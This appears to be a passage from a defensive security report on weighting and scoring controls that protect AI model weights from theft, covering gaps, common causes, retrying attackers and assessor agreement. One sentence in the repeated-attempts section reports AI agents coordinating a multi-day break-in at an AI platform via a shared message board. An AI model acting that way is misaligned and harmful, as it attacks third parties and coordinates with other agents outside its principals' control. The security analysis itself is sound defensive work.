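Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed about effectiveness partly because they were picturing different systems. In the invented model without encryption, the outbound limit has an importance of 0.094 when the weight interface fails 20% of the time. Its importance would be 0.009 if the interface failed only 2% of the time, and 50 times as much, 0.47, if the interface were useless.

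## Scoring several partial gaps together

The outbound limit matters five times as much if the weight interface is useless, so a developer with gaps in both is worse off than the separate control weights indicate. Multiplying a gap by its control weight gives the exact effect of that gap alone, but assessors seldom find just one. To score several, they must express each gap as a failure probability, enter them all in the model at once, and consider whether the barriers could fail together.

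### Gaps on one route and on alternative routes

Take the invented developer before it encrypts stray copies, and suppose the assessor finds weaknesses in the interface, the outbound limit or both.

| Failure probability of interface and limit | Chance of theft | Rise in percentage points (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 (no gaps) | 5.9% | – |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 7.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 9.7% | 3.8 |
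| 0.5 and 0.5 | 16.8% | 10.8 |

Adding the two separate rises gives 5.2 points, about half the true figure, because a thief has to beat the interface and then the limit. When both are weak, the thief is more likely to reach the limit and more likely to get past it.

For two gaps, a third term corrects the sum:

**Joint rise = I₁Δ₁ + I₂Δ₂ + JΔ₁Δ₂**

Here *I* is each barrier's importance and Δ is the increase in its failure probability. *J*, which reliability engineers call joint importance, is how much one barrier's importance changes per unit increase in the other's failure probability. For the interface and the limit, *J* is 0.95 × 0.496, or 0.471. The last term is therefore 0.471 × 0.3 × 0.4, or the missing 5.7 points.

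*J* is negative when the barriers are on alternative routes. Suppose credential protection weakens from 0.3 to 0.6 and supplier vetting from 0.2 to 0.6. Separately, these gaps add 0.41 and 0.48 points to the chance of theft. Together they add 0.68, about three quarters of the sum, because an attacker who already has a stolen login gains little from a compromised supplier.

With three or more gaps, the formula needs a term for every combination, so entering all the new failure probabilities and recalculating is easier. The assessor can then reverse one gap at a time to see what each repair would achieve. When both the interface and the limit are at 0.5, restoring the limit lowers the chance of theft by 9.4 points, and restoring the interface lowers it by 7.1. Restoring both lowers it by 10.8 points, the full increase that the gaps caused. Adding the separate reductions would overstate this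 benefit because either repair interrupts the same routes.

### Turning "partly met" into a failure probability

Before recalculating, the assessor has to replace "partly met" with a number. That number depends on how well the control works where it is in place, what it doesn't cover, and whether an attacker can find and use those gaps.

A control that falls short of a standard does not necessarily lose protection in proportion to the shortfall. For example, RAND asks for critical updates on production systems within seven days at SL3, compared with 21 days for security updates at SL2. A developer that takes 21 days leaves each flaw open three times as long, but the delay helps only attackers who need between seven and 21 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. Faster attackers would succeed under either rule, and slower ones would fail under either. The assessor therefore has to estimate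 how likely the chosen attacker is to fall within that range.

Some requirements limit how many people have a certain kind of access. At SL3, for example, RAND allows no more than 20 people to copy the model weights. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of helping a thief, the chance that at least one would help would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. With 60 people, it would be 26%. In the invented model, raising the failure probability of personnel vetting from 0.1 to 0.26 adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of theft, because an insider still has to get past the interface and the limit. But people authorized to copy the weights may already be past the interface, in which case they need a separate route on the diagram.

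For incomplete coverage, the calculation depends on whether the attacker arrives at a random system or looks for an unprotected one:

- **Random arrival:** *f* = *c* × *f*(covered) + (1 − *c*) × *f*(uncovered)
- **Deliberate search:** *f* = *q* × *f*(uncovered) + (1 − *q*) × *f*(covered)

Here *f* is the failure probability, *c* is the share of systems covered and *q* is the chance that the attacker finds an uncovered one. Suppose the outbound limit covers 90% of connections, fails 10% of the time on those, and does nothing on the rest. An attacker who uses a random connection has a 19% chance of getting past the limit. If the attacker can search for an uncovered connection and has an 80% chance of finding one, the chance of getting past the limit is 82%. The chance of theft is 6.8% in the first case and 12.7% in the second, although the developer would report 90% coverage in both.

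Attackers may not need to search for a gap. If 90% of accounts use multifactor authentication and an attacker has stolen passwords for 20 random accounts, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those accounts lacks it. Coverage is also a poor measure when a control has a bypass. RAND warns that approval by a second person must be impossible to bypass, for example with a command that forces a change through. Recording two approvals for 99% of changes offers little protection if an attacker can use such a command to make the change they need.

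Gaps in time work similarly. A security team that watches alarms from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays covers 36% of the week. If copying takes ten hours, an attacker can start on Friday night and finish before anyone returns. If it takes two weeks, the transfer must run during working hours, so part-time monitoring may be almost as good as full-time. RAND addresses quick attacks at SL4 by delaying changes to the interface's code, for example by 24 hours. This stops someone who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight.

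The stray-copy control's failure probability of 0.05 might be the product of a 25% chance that a copy exists outside the store and a 20% chance that the attacker finds it. If the developer's searches for copies leave out a research cluster, the chance that a stray copy exists might rise to 50%. The failure probability would then be 0.1, and the chance of theft would rise from 5.9% to 10.9%.

An assessor who can't settle on one number should do the calculation with both ends of a range. For the outbound limit above, a range of 0.19 to 0.82 gives a chance of theft between 6.8% and 12.7%. The range also shows what to investigate next, which here is how easily someone inside the network could find the uncovered connections.

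### Barriers that fail together

So far, the calculations treat the barriers as independent. A common cause, meaning one event that defeats several barriers, breaks this assumption. Suppose again that one administrator account controls both the interface and the limit, and that an attacker inside the network has a 0.05 chance of taking it over. The chance of beating both barriers is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.069

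That is more than three times the 0.02 for independent barriers, and it raises the chance of theft to 8.3%. The effect is greatest when the barriers are otherwise strong:

| Failure probability of interface and limit | Both fail, without the shared account | Both fail, with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.288 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.050 |

Unless the developer protects the account or splits its powers, the chance that the interface and the limit both fail will stay at 5% or more, however much the developer spends on them. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two barriers therefore produces a much larger error when both barriers are excellent than when both are poor.

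Common causes of failure make it more likely that all the barriers on a single route fail together, but less likely that at least one of several alternative routes is open. In the invented model, where failures are independent, at least one of the three entry barriers fails in 49.6% of operations. If the other two failed only in operations where credential protection also failed, that figure would be 30%. Assuming independence is therefore usually cautious for entry barriers, but it can be dangerously optimistic for barriers on the same route.

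To find common causes, the assessor can take each pair of barriers on a route and list the accounts, software, suppliers and staff that both rely on. Each shared item goes on the diagram as a separate barrier. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues deals with one such cause by requiring links between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. Two devices from the same supplier might contain the same flaw, and an attacker who knew of it could defeat both.

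### Repeated attempts

The model gives the chance of theft in one operation, but a developer may face many. RAND's OC4 category includes nations that can carry out more than 100 such operations a year, though not necessarily against the same target.

The effect of repeated attempts depends on what the failure probability describes. If each operation has an independent 5% chance of finding a stray copy, ten operations have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If 5% is the chance that a copy exists where a competent attacker would find it, the ten operations will probably all succeed or all fail, and the overall chance stays close to 5%. The assessor should record which meaning applies, because 5% could mean either.

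Retries also raise the chance of success more on long routes. Suppose the attacker gets two independent tries at every barrier in the model. The chance of getting a stray copy roughly doubles, from 5% to 9.8%. The chance of success through the protected store rises fivefold, from 1% to 5.1%, because the attacker is more likely to pass every barrier on that route. The total chance of theft is then 14.4%.

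Attackers gain even more if they keep their progress. Consider a route with three barriers, each with a 0.1 probability of failing on any attempt. An attacker who restarts whenever a barrier holds has about a 3% chance of succeeding in 30 attempts. One who keeps each foothold, and can try each barrier ten times, has a 28% chance. Automated attackers can also build on one another's steps. METR, an AI evaluation group, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents used a shared message board in July 2026 to coordinate a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

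Monitoring is worth more against such attackers than a single-attempt model suggests. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt beats a barrier, and *d* the chance that the security team notices a failed attempt and ends the operation. An attacker who retries until they succeed or the team stops them has this chance of success:

**p / (p + (1 − p) × d)**

For an interface with *p* = 0.2, an attacker with unlimited retries would eventually succeed if nobody were watching. If the team catches half of all failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to one in three.

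### Attackers who watch and switch

Real attackers can also choose their next attempt based on how the last one went. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* calculates the best such strategy for a large class of diagrams. In these diagrams, controls are either in series, so that the attacker must beat one before trying the next, or in parallel, so that beating any one is enough. The invented model has this form.

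In the paper's model, each attempt takes time. The chance of success at a control never rises after a failure, and after a fixed number of failures the control locks the attacker out. The paper scores a successful attack by *e*^(−λT), where *T* is the total time and λ sets how quickly the score falls with time. The paper notes that the time spent on an attempt can equally represent the risk of detection, in which case the score is the chance of reaching the target before anyone notices.

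There are far too many possible strategies to compare one by one. The paper proves that the attacker can instead give each available control a number, called an index, and always attack the one with the highest. The index measures how good an alternative would have to be before the attacker preferred it to another attempt at this control. For a control directly in front of the target, it is:

**Index = βp / (1 − β(1 − p))**

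Here *p* is the chance that the next attempt succeeds and β is the chance of staying undetected during it. For earlier controls, the calculation also includes the value of whatever lies beyond them. A control's index doesn't depend on how many times the attacker has failed at the alternatives, which keeps the calculation manageable.

A diagram that repeats a shared step can lead an assessor to underestimate a competent attacker. In one example, the attacker can start with either a slow control that they are certain to defeat or a quicker one that leads to 20 further controls, each of which they can try once with a 10% chance of success. The best strategy starts with the quicker control and scores 0.177. If the diagram gives each of the 20 controls its own copy of the earlier step, the slow control appears best, and choosing it scores only 0.082, less than half the attacker's best score.

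The paper tested its method on three types of artificial network and two published examples, an attack on a password-protected file and an attempt to gain administrator rights. The method found the indices in under 15 seconds in every case, while a standard solver finished none of them in 15 minutes. The paper also calculates where defenders should add a fixed total amount of delay, and warns that planning for an attacker who follows a simple rule of thumb can lead to poor choices.

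These tests measure computing time, so they don't show whether real attackers behave like the model. The assumption about failures excludes attackers who learn from them. The defender sets the delays in advance and doesn't change them during the attack. Each control can appear only once and must succeed or fail independently, so an assessor would have to draw a shared administrator account as a control of its own. The method also doesn't cover steps that an attacker must all complete but can take in any order, such as stealing an encrypted disk and its key.

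For most assessments, the simpler calculation with two or three tries per barrier is probably enough. The order of attempts affects the chance of theft only when each attempt takes time or risks detection, and in that case an assessor should consider the full method.

### Independent security layers

Probability estimates are least reliable against attackers whose methods the defender doesn't know. RAND therefore raises the number of independent security layers from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a security failure of the whole system.

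This is much stricter than asking whether a thief would succeed. An attacker facing eight layers has to beat all eight, but the developer fails the review if even one is unsound. If each layer independently had a 90% chance of passing its test, a developer would pass 81% of the time with two layers and only 43% of the time with eight. The strictness makes sense because the extra layers are meant to stop attacks that nobody has foreseen. A developer that could excuse a broken layer by pointing to the others would gradually lose that protection. RAND justifies the higher numbers of layers by citing attackers' growing supply of unknown flaws and unexpected methods, but doesn't explain why the numbers should be exactly four and eight.

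On a route diagram, a layer that can prevent theft alone is a cut, a set of barriers that blocks every route. If a developer has *k* layers with no barrier in common, every route crosses each layer at a different barrier. The requirement therefore means that every route must contain at least *k* independent barriers.

The invented developer fails this test for two layers because all three minimal cuts include the stray-copy control, so no two are separate. Making that control more reliable would lower the chance of theft without adding a second layer. Encrypting stray copies and keeping the keys elsewhere would add one. The stray-copy control and the interface could then form one layer, and the encryption and the outbound limit another. These layers count as independent only if no shared account controls both the interface and the outbound limit. The developer would still fall short of SL4's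 four layers because each route through the protected store has only three barriers.

Having *k* barriers on every route doesn't always guarantee *k* separate layers. Suppose any two of three executives can approve the release of a copy. A thief has to corrupt two of them, so every route has two barriers. But blocking every route requires at least two honest executives, and three people can't form two separate pairs, so the approval rule is a single layer. In a diagram where each route is a simple sequence of steps, the smallest number of barriers on any route does equal the largest possible number of separate layers.

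### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, developed a similar count for computer networks. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. They assume that nobody can measure how likely such flaws are, so they count the distinct zero-days that each possible attack would need. The network's *k* is the smallest of these counts. Flaws that are already public add nothing to the count, because the attacker already knows about them.

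The measure counts a flaw once even if the attacker uses it twice, so it accounts for common causes. In the paper's example, an outside attacker wants to control an internal machine behind a firewall. A second machine is reachable from outside, and both run the same remote-login service. If the reachable machine accepts logins from anywhere, one flaw in that service gives the attacker both machines, so *k* is 1. If it accepts logins only from approved addresses, the attacker needs a second flaw, so *k* is 2. A scan for known flaws would rate the two arrangements as equally secure.

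Some of their results go against common advice. In one network, three web servers run the same software, and replacing it with three different programs leaves *k* unchanged because the attacker needs to break into only one server. The change might even help the attacker. If each program had an independent 10% chance of containing a usable flaw, there would be a 27% chance that at least one did, and *k* would not reflect the added risk.

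Another case adds a backup server for a valuable machine. Without the backup, *k* is 2. With it, *k* is 1, 2 or 3, depending on where the administrator puts the server. The value of 3 assumes that the attacker must compromise both the machine and its backup, which is reasonable if the aim is to destroy data. A thief needs only one copy of the model weights, so an extra copy can lower *k* or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

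Finding *k* exactly is NP-hard, although checking that it reaches a fixed threshold takes polynomial time. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the method also assumes a complete attack graph. The count treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find, whether they are in a hardened interface or a neglected printer. People are even harder to model. Wang and colleagues represent an insider as someone who starts with access, and if every machine might have an insider, no network is safe against even a single zero-day. Counting barriers of all kinds avoids this problem because it includes vetting and approval by a second person.

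How large *k* should be depends on the attacker. Wang and colleagues note that the Stuxnet worm used four zero-days to spread. Its creators evidently had all four available at once, even though no single path required them all. A *k* of 2 would therefore give a developer little assurance against a similar attacker.

### Three rules for one overall score

An assessor who wants a single score can combine the gaps by adding points, multiplying failure probabilities along each route, or counting the barriers on the route with the fewest. The table applies each rule to the developer after it encrypts its stray copies. The additive column starts from the 1.5% chance of theft with no gaps and adds each gap's separate effect.

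| Gaps | Additive points | Product along routes | Fewest barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2 |
| Interface and limit both weakened to 0.5 | 6.9% | 12.8% | 2 |
| Keys stored beside the stray copy | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1 |
| Outbound limit missing | 10.4% | 10.4% | 2 |
| Interface and limit both missing | 14.3% | 49.9% | 1 |

Adding points is easy to explain and check, and it is accurate for any one gap. It is badly wrong in the last row, where the gaps are on the same routes. The additive score suggests a one-in-seven chance of theft, but once the attacker is inside the network, no controls block access to the model weights.

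The product is correct in every row if the failure probabilities are right and the diagram includes every common cause. It can still make a fragile design look safe. If the stray-copy control failed only once in a thousand operations, storing the keys beside the copy would barely change the chance of theft, but a single unforeseen flaw in that control would then be enough to lose the weights.

Counting barriers exposes this fragility and needs no probabilities. But it gives the developer with two badly weakened barriers the same score as the one with no gaps, because a weak barrier still counts as one. It also ranks misplaced keys as worse than a missing outbound limit, even though the missing limit makes theft almost twice as likely, and it gives the same score whether there is one short route or a hundred.

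If each barrier is worth −log₁₀ of its failure probability in points, adding up the points along a route is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A barrier that fails half the time is worth 0.3 points, one that fails a tenth of the time is worth 1, and one that fails once in a thousand operations is worth 3. The route with the lowest total is the attacker's best single option. Counting barriers is the same calculation with every barrier worth one point, regardless of its strength.

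An assessor can count barriers first, because a developer with fewer than two independent barriers on any route lacks the two layers that SL3 requires, whatever its other scores. Barriers that can fail from a common cause should count as one, and the assessor should set a minimum strength below which a barrier doesn't count at all. The assessor can then use the product to judge how serious the remaining gaps are and which repairs would help most. Additive points are adequate for a developer with a single gap, or with several small gaps on alternative routes, though in the second case they slightly overstate the danger.

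## Getting the same control weights from different assessors

The score depends on the assessor's diagram and probability estimates, whichever rule turns the gaps into one score. A second assessor could examine the same developer, make no arithmetic errors and still rank its controls differently. Anyone comparing two developers needs to know how large this effect is, because a difference between their scores might come from the assessors rather than the developers' security.

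### Where assessors can differ

The invented developer, before it encrypts stray copies, shows what each kind of disagreement can do.

| What assessors disagree about | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which routes exist | One assessor misses the stray copy | Its control gets no weight, and the outbound limit ranks first |
| How finely to split routes | One assessor divides the supplier route into three | Under route counting, every control's share changes |
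| Which step a control acts on | Approval by a second person counts as part of personnel vetting or as part of the weight interface | The barrier it belongs to has an importance of 0.011 or 0.047 |
| Failure probabilities | The outbound limit fails 10% or 30% of the time | The importance of the weight interface is 0.047 or 0.141 |
| Formula | Route counting or Birnbaum importance | The stray-copy control ranks joint last or first |

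A standard formula settles only the last row. The other rows concern the developer's system and how to describe it, and two assessors can disagree on those even if they use the same spreadsheet.

### Splitting one route into several

Suppose the first assessor draws one route for malicious supplier code, while the second draws separate routes for code that arrives in a software library, a cloud provider's tools or the built-in software of a network device. The same supplier vetting blocks all three of the second assessor's routes.

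| Barrier | Share with one supplier route | Share with three |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier vetting | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Stray-copy control | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Weight interface and outbound limit (each) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Credential protection and personnel vetting (each) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |

Supplier vetting now appears to matter three times as much as the stray-copy control, although nothing in the system has changed. The assessor can correct this by merging routes with identical barriers, which turns the three supplier routes back into one minimal attack set. Merging doesn't help if the assessor also divides vetting into three reviews, one for each kind of supplier, because the three routes then have different barriers and the reviews together get 19% again.

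Birnbaum importance avoids the problem as long as the total probability stays the same. The chance that malicious code arrives through any supplier was 0.2, so three independent ways in should each have a chance of about 0.072, because 1 − 0.928³ is about 0.2. An assessor who gave each of them the original 0.2 would raise the combined chance to 0.488 and the importance of the outbound limit from 0.094 to 0.129, even though the risk had not changed.

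Adding up the importances of a control's parts can also give the wrong weight for the whole control. With the correct probabilities, each of the three reviews has an importance of about 0.010, for a total of 0.031. But supplier vetting as a whole still has an importance of 0.012, because an attacker who gets past one review gains little from the failure of another. To weight the group, the assessor should compare the chance of theft when all three reviews fail with the chance when none do.

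The Shapley value is less sensitive than route counting to splitting one control into several. Dividing vetting into three reviews lowers the stray-copy control's value from 0.683 to 0.673.

### Disagreement under a fixed formula

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws, shows how much assessors can disagree even when they all calculate scores the same way. Users choose values for eight properties of a flaw, and a published formula converts them into a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement.

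For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% of users said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local, which gave a coefficient of 0.33. Another property, scope, records whether a flaw affects components beyond its own security boundary. Users split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws the researchers analysed, with coefficients below 0.1. Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of their flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. Of all the repeated ratings, 43% changed. An assessor may therefore disagree with their own earlier work.

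Wunder and colleagues chose properties that experts had called troublesome, so these figures describe the hardest parts of CVSS. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but users who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of the sample had never read those documents. Written rules for drawing routes would probably work best on the form that assessors fill in, so that nobody has to look for them.

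One participant admitted picking an arbitrary value because it forced the score down to "low". Assessors who can watch the control weights change as they type may do the same, perhaps without noticing.

Assessors can agree much more closely when more of the work is done in advance. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated 25 threats with a shared scoring guide. The researchers supplied the list of threats, fixed the system design for each one and gave everyone two practice examples. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and choosing a band is easier than estimating a number, but it suggests that people can apply a common scale consistently once somebody has defined what they are rating.

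### Agreeing on the list

Deciding what to rate is harder. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, matched ATT&CK techniques to 73 security tasks for software suppliers in four ways: by following chains of existing mappings, by asking a language model, by using ATT&CK's own mitigations, and by reading reports of three well-known attacks. The four methods produced 4,458 different pairs in total, but at least three of the four methods produced only 251 of the same pairs, or 6%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

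For a later version, two of the researchers independently judged a shortlist of 437 pairs, using the same descriptions of techniques and tasks. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was 0.85. They disagreed on 26 pairs, which a third researcher helped to settle. The earlier result compares methods and this one compares people, but an assessor who starts without a shortlist is more like the four methods, while one who checks a shared shortlist is more like the two researchers.

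Studies in which people label attack reports with ATT&CK techniques fall in between:

- Two annotators checked ready-made labels in 25 reports for *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) and reached a kappa of 0.67.
- *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) gives a mean of 0.68 across 114 techniques, but 43% of the techniques fell short of the paper's quality threshold of 0.7.
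- Annotators for *CTI2TTP* (2026), who had training and a written guide to common disputes, reached 0.76 before anyone settled their differences.

The reports and tasks varied, so the higher figure doesn't prove that training caused the improvement.

*Beyond Single Reports* (2026) lists the controls that are left out when an automated method overlooks a technique in a report. Similarly, an assessor who overlooks a step on a route diagram gives no credit to the controls that act only on that step.

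There is little evidence on how best to search for threats. One experiment compared two versions of STRIDE, a checklist for threat modelling. Teams that went through a system component by component were more productive and precise than teams that examined each interaction between components. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), whose participants were computer science students, found the opposite. Until someone explains the reversal, there is no strong case for making every assessor search the same way.

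### What experts on model weights disagree about

RAND's interviews are the best evidence about expert disagreement on model weights specifically. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some would have made SL3 slightly stricter or looser, or changed a few of its measures. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two assessors with those views would give the same barrier very different failure probabilities.

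The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in a level than about which measures contribute most to security. Control weights are meant to represent those contributions. The experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have authorised access to the model weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

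Experts' opinions on attack vectors similarly varied little for ordinary computer intrusions, but widely for physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and wiretaps. The experts agreed more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do. They mostly agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

RAND describes these patterns but gives no agreement statistics, and readers can't calculate them from its published scores. The experts saw tentative scores and suggested changes, most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some later discussed the scores in workshops. This is a sensible way to produce one table, but it doesn't show how closely the experts would have agreed if each had worked alone.

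Some of this disagreement would barely affect the invented developer. Personnel vetting, for example, is in one of the disputed areas, but it affects the chance of theft far less than the stray-copy control does. Assessors can therefore use provisional control weights to decide which disagreements are worth their time.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the methods behind AI models, found that experts' views on physical security depended on their professional background. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as signal-shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Two assessors from the same profession might therefore agree closely while overlooking the same things.

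*Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) asked 39 security experts to rank attack vectors. They disagreed so much about one vector that a single expert might have given it any of the ten ranks. Some groups of experts were much more consistent than others.

### Estimating probabilities with people and language models

Expert panels can reduce misunderstandings before they estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals attack small companies with ransomware. The study used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate privately, discuss the results and then estimate privately again. For each item, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true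 value lay between those two.

The nine experts varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. Murray and colleagues then gave the same task to a language model playing five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were up to 70% lower.

This is mildly encouraging for route calculations, which need only probabilities. However, a probability can't exceed 1, so estimates have less room to differ. Small differences also build up along a route. If one assessor's estimates are all 6% higher than another's, the product of their estimates is 19% higher for a route with three barriers and 79% higher for one with ten.

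An expert's stated uncertainty didn't reliably predict whether others would agree. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another. The simulated experts varied less than the human ones, which could mean that they were right to agree or that five personas simulated by one model don't provide five separate opinions.

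Murray and colleagues decided against attack trees in their own work, partly because a tree of one network would not represent a whole class of victims. That isn't a problem for an assessor examining a single developer, but their other objections still apply. Data on particular networks is scarce, and a detailed tree may need more estimates than experts can provide. Even without a tree, each member of the panel had to make 50 estimates for one scenario.

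### Language models judging controls on attack graphs

*Structured but Fragile*, the study closest to path-based weighting, tested language models. In its main experiments, four models chose controls for seven attack graphs under various budgets. Four models then rated each choice on a six-point scale, along with the set calculated to be best and a deliberately poor set. On the smallest graph, with six nodes, sets with lower calculated risk tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.87. On the largest, with 30 nodes, the correlation was only 0.27.

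When the researchers labelled the poor set "optimal", its average score was 3.44, compared with 1.76 without a label. The best set scored 4.82 without a label. In a version that asked for numerical scores and didn't mention risk reduction, the mislabelled poor set beat the best one in 71% of comparisons.

The researchers also replaced the names of the controls with numbers. When the raters could see the attack graph, they gave low marks to a strategy that picks the most effective controls regardless of their position. When the researchers removed the graph, this strategy's score rose from 3.77 to 5.42, the highest of all. The raters were then making the mistake that path-based weighting is meant to avoid.

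Newer models may be harder to mislead, and human assessors may react differently. Giving every rater the diagram and hiding who proposed what are easy precautions in any case.

No published study appears to have measured whether different assessors derive the same control weights from theft routes. The CVSS, report-labelling and ransomware studies involve related skills but different tasks, and *Structured but Fragile* tests language models against a calculated optimum. RAND's interviews concern model weights but not routes. Assessors will probably agree fairly well if they work from a shared list of routes and much less well if each has to draw one up from scratch, but this is an untested inference.

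### A protocol for two teams

A protocol based on this evidence would standardise the parts that people describe inconsistently, while leaving two teams free to disagree about the facts.

To get the same control weights, assessors should start from the same reference model for the security level, with a numbered list of routes and barriers. Each release of the model has a version number and a record of what changed. Hamer and colleagues do this for their mapping, whose second version adds to the first without changing or removing any of the original pairs. Maintainers of a route model will sometimes need to correct or remove a route, so the record should also give the reason for each change. Assessors can then tell whether a control weight changed because of something the developer did or because of a revision to the reference model.

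The next part is a short set of rules for drawing and matching:

- Split a step only if the parts have different barriers, or if the same barrier works differently on them.
- Merge routes that have exactly the same barriers.
- After a split, check that the parts still combine to the original probability.
- Place each control at the step it would stop, note whether it works alone, and draw anything that two barriers share as a separate barrier.

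The teams choose each probability from a set of bands. RAND's feasibility bands are 20 percentage points wide, which is too coarse for this, since five of the invented model's six barriers would fall in the lowest one. A better scale has values about three times apart, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and assessors pick the value nearest by ratio. This changes the stray-copy control from 0.05 to 0.03, and supplier vetting and the weight interface from 0.2 to 0.3. The calculated chance of theft falls from 5.9% to 4.6%. The ranking of controls stays the same, except that credential protection and supplier vetting now tie.

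Rounding estimates to bands can create disagreements near the edge of a band. Estimates of 0.17 and 0.18 are practically identical, but the first rounds to 0.1 and the second to 0.3. The teams should keep their original estimates, with a lowest and highest plausible value, so that they can recognise such cases.

Two teams then work separately, using the same evidence about the developer. Each team should include people from more than one professional background. Before opening the reference model, each team looks for theft routes on its own, and the teams can use different search methods. They fix their diagrams and probabilities before calculating any control weights, which makes it harder to adjust the inputs until the weights seem right.

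The teams should reconcile their routes first and their probabilities last, because debating the failure probability of a barrier that only one team has drawn is pointless. They can find the cause of a difference by swapping one part of their assessments at a time. Suppose the second team believes that the developer encrypts stray copies and stores the keys elsewhere, and that the outbound limit fails 20% of the time. Its weight for the stray-copy control is 0.098, compared with the first team's 0.990. Putting the second team's probability for the limit into the first team's diagram lowers the weight only to 0.980. Nearly all of the difference comes from the encryption, so the teams should check where the keys are stored.

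If assessors can't settle a question such as whether the developer encrypts its copies, they should report both results. Averaging the two weights would give 0.54, which is wrong either way. A third person can decide smaller disputes, as in Hamer and colleagues' work.

### Statistics to report

The teams should calculate their agreement before they reconcile, since afterwards it will be high by design. No single statistic is enough.

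Spearman's rank correlation compares the two teams' rankings. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of controls and *d* is the difference between a control's two ranks. If the rankings differ only in the order of the outbound limit and the weight interface, the correlation is 0.94. Swapping the two least important controls would also give 0.94, so the teams should publish the control weights with the correlation.

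Krippendorff's alpha suits the earlier stages, such as matching controls to steps and choosing bands. *CTI-HAL* (2025), a set of attack reports labelled by two annotators, gives the formula:

**α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance**

Correcting for chance matters because most controls have nothing to do with most steps. Suppose two teams assess 100 control-step pairs. Both accept five, both reject 85, and they disagree on ten. They agree on 90% of the pairs, but mostly by rejecting obvious mismatches. The disagreement expected by chance is 18.1%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. *CTI-HAL* classifies values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate.

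The teams should compare bands using the version of alpha for ordered categories, which treats a one-band difference as less serious than a three-band difference. The choice of statistic can change how much agreement they appear to have. Wunder and colleagues found similar splits of opinion about the attack vector of two flaws, but Finn's coefficient was 0.75 for one and 0.21 for the other, because the competing answers were adjacent on the scale for the first flaw and further apart for the second.

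The last figure to report is how often the highest-weighted controls stay the same when the inputs change. Tracking the top five is reasonable in a full assessment with dozens of controls.

### A sensitivity test on the invented model

An assessor can test the ranking by halving or doubling each of the six failure probabilities. For each of the 64 (2⁶) combinations, the assessor recalculates Birnbaum importance and compares the new ranking with the original.

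| Result | Share of the 64 runs |
|---|---|
| The stray-copy control ranks first | 100% |
| The same three controls lead, in any order | 94% |
| The same five controls lead, in any order | 56% |
| The whole ranking is unchanged | 31% |

The ranking is dependable at the top but poor at the bottom. With only six controls, the top five change whenever a different control comes last, and last place is unstable because the three entry barriers are so close together. The top three change in only four runs, when the weight interface fails 40% of the time and all three entry barriers are at their strongest. The interface then drops to last place, and the rank correlation with the original is 0.66, the lowest of any run.

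The chance of theft varies much more, from 2.6% to 15.8%. An assessor could reasonably tell this developer to deal with stray copies first, but shouldn't claim to know that its chance of theft is 5.9%.

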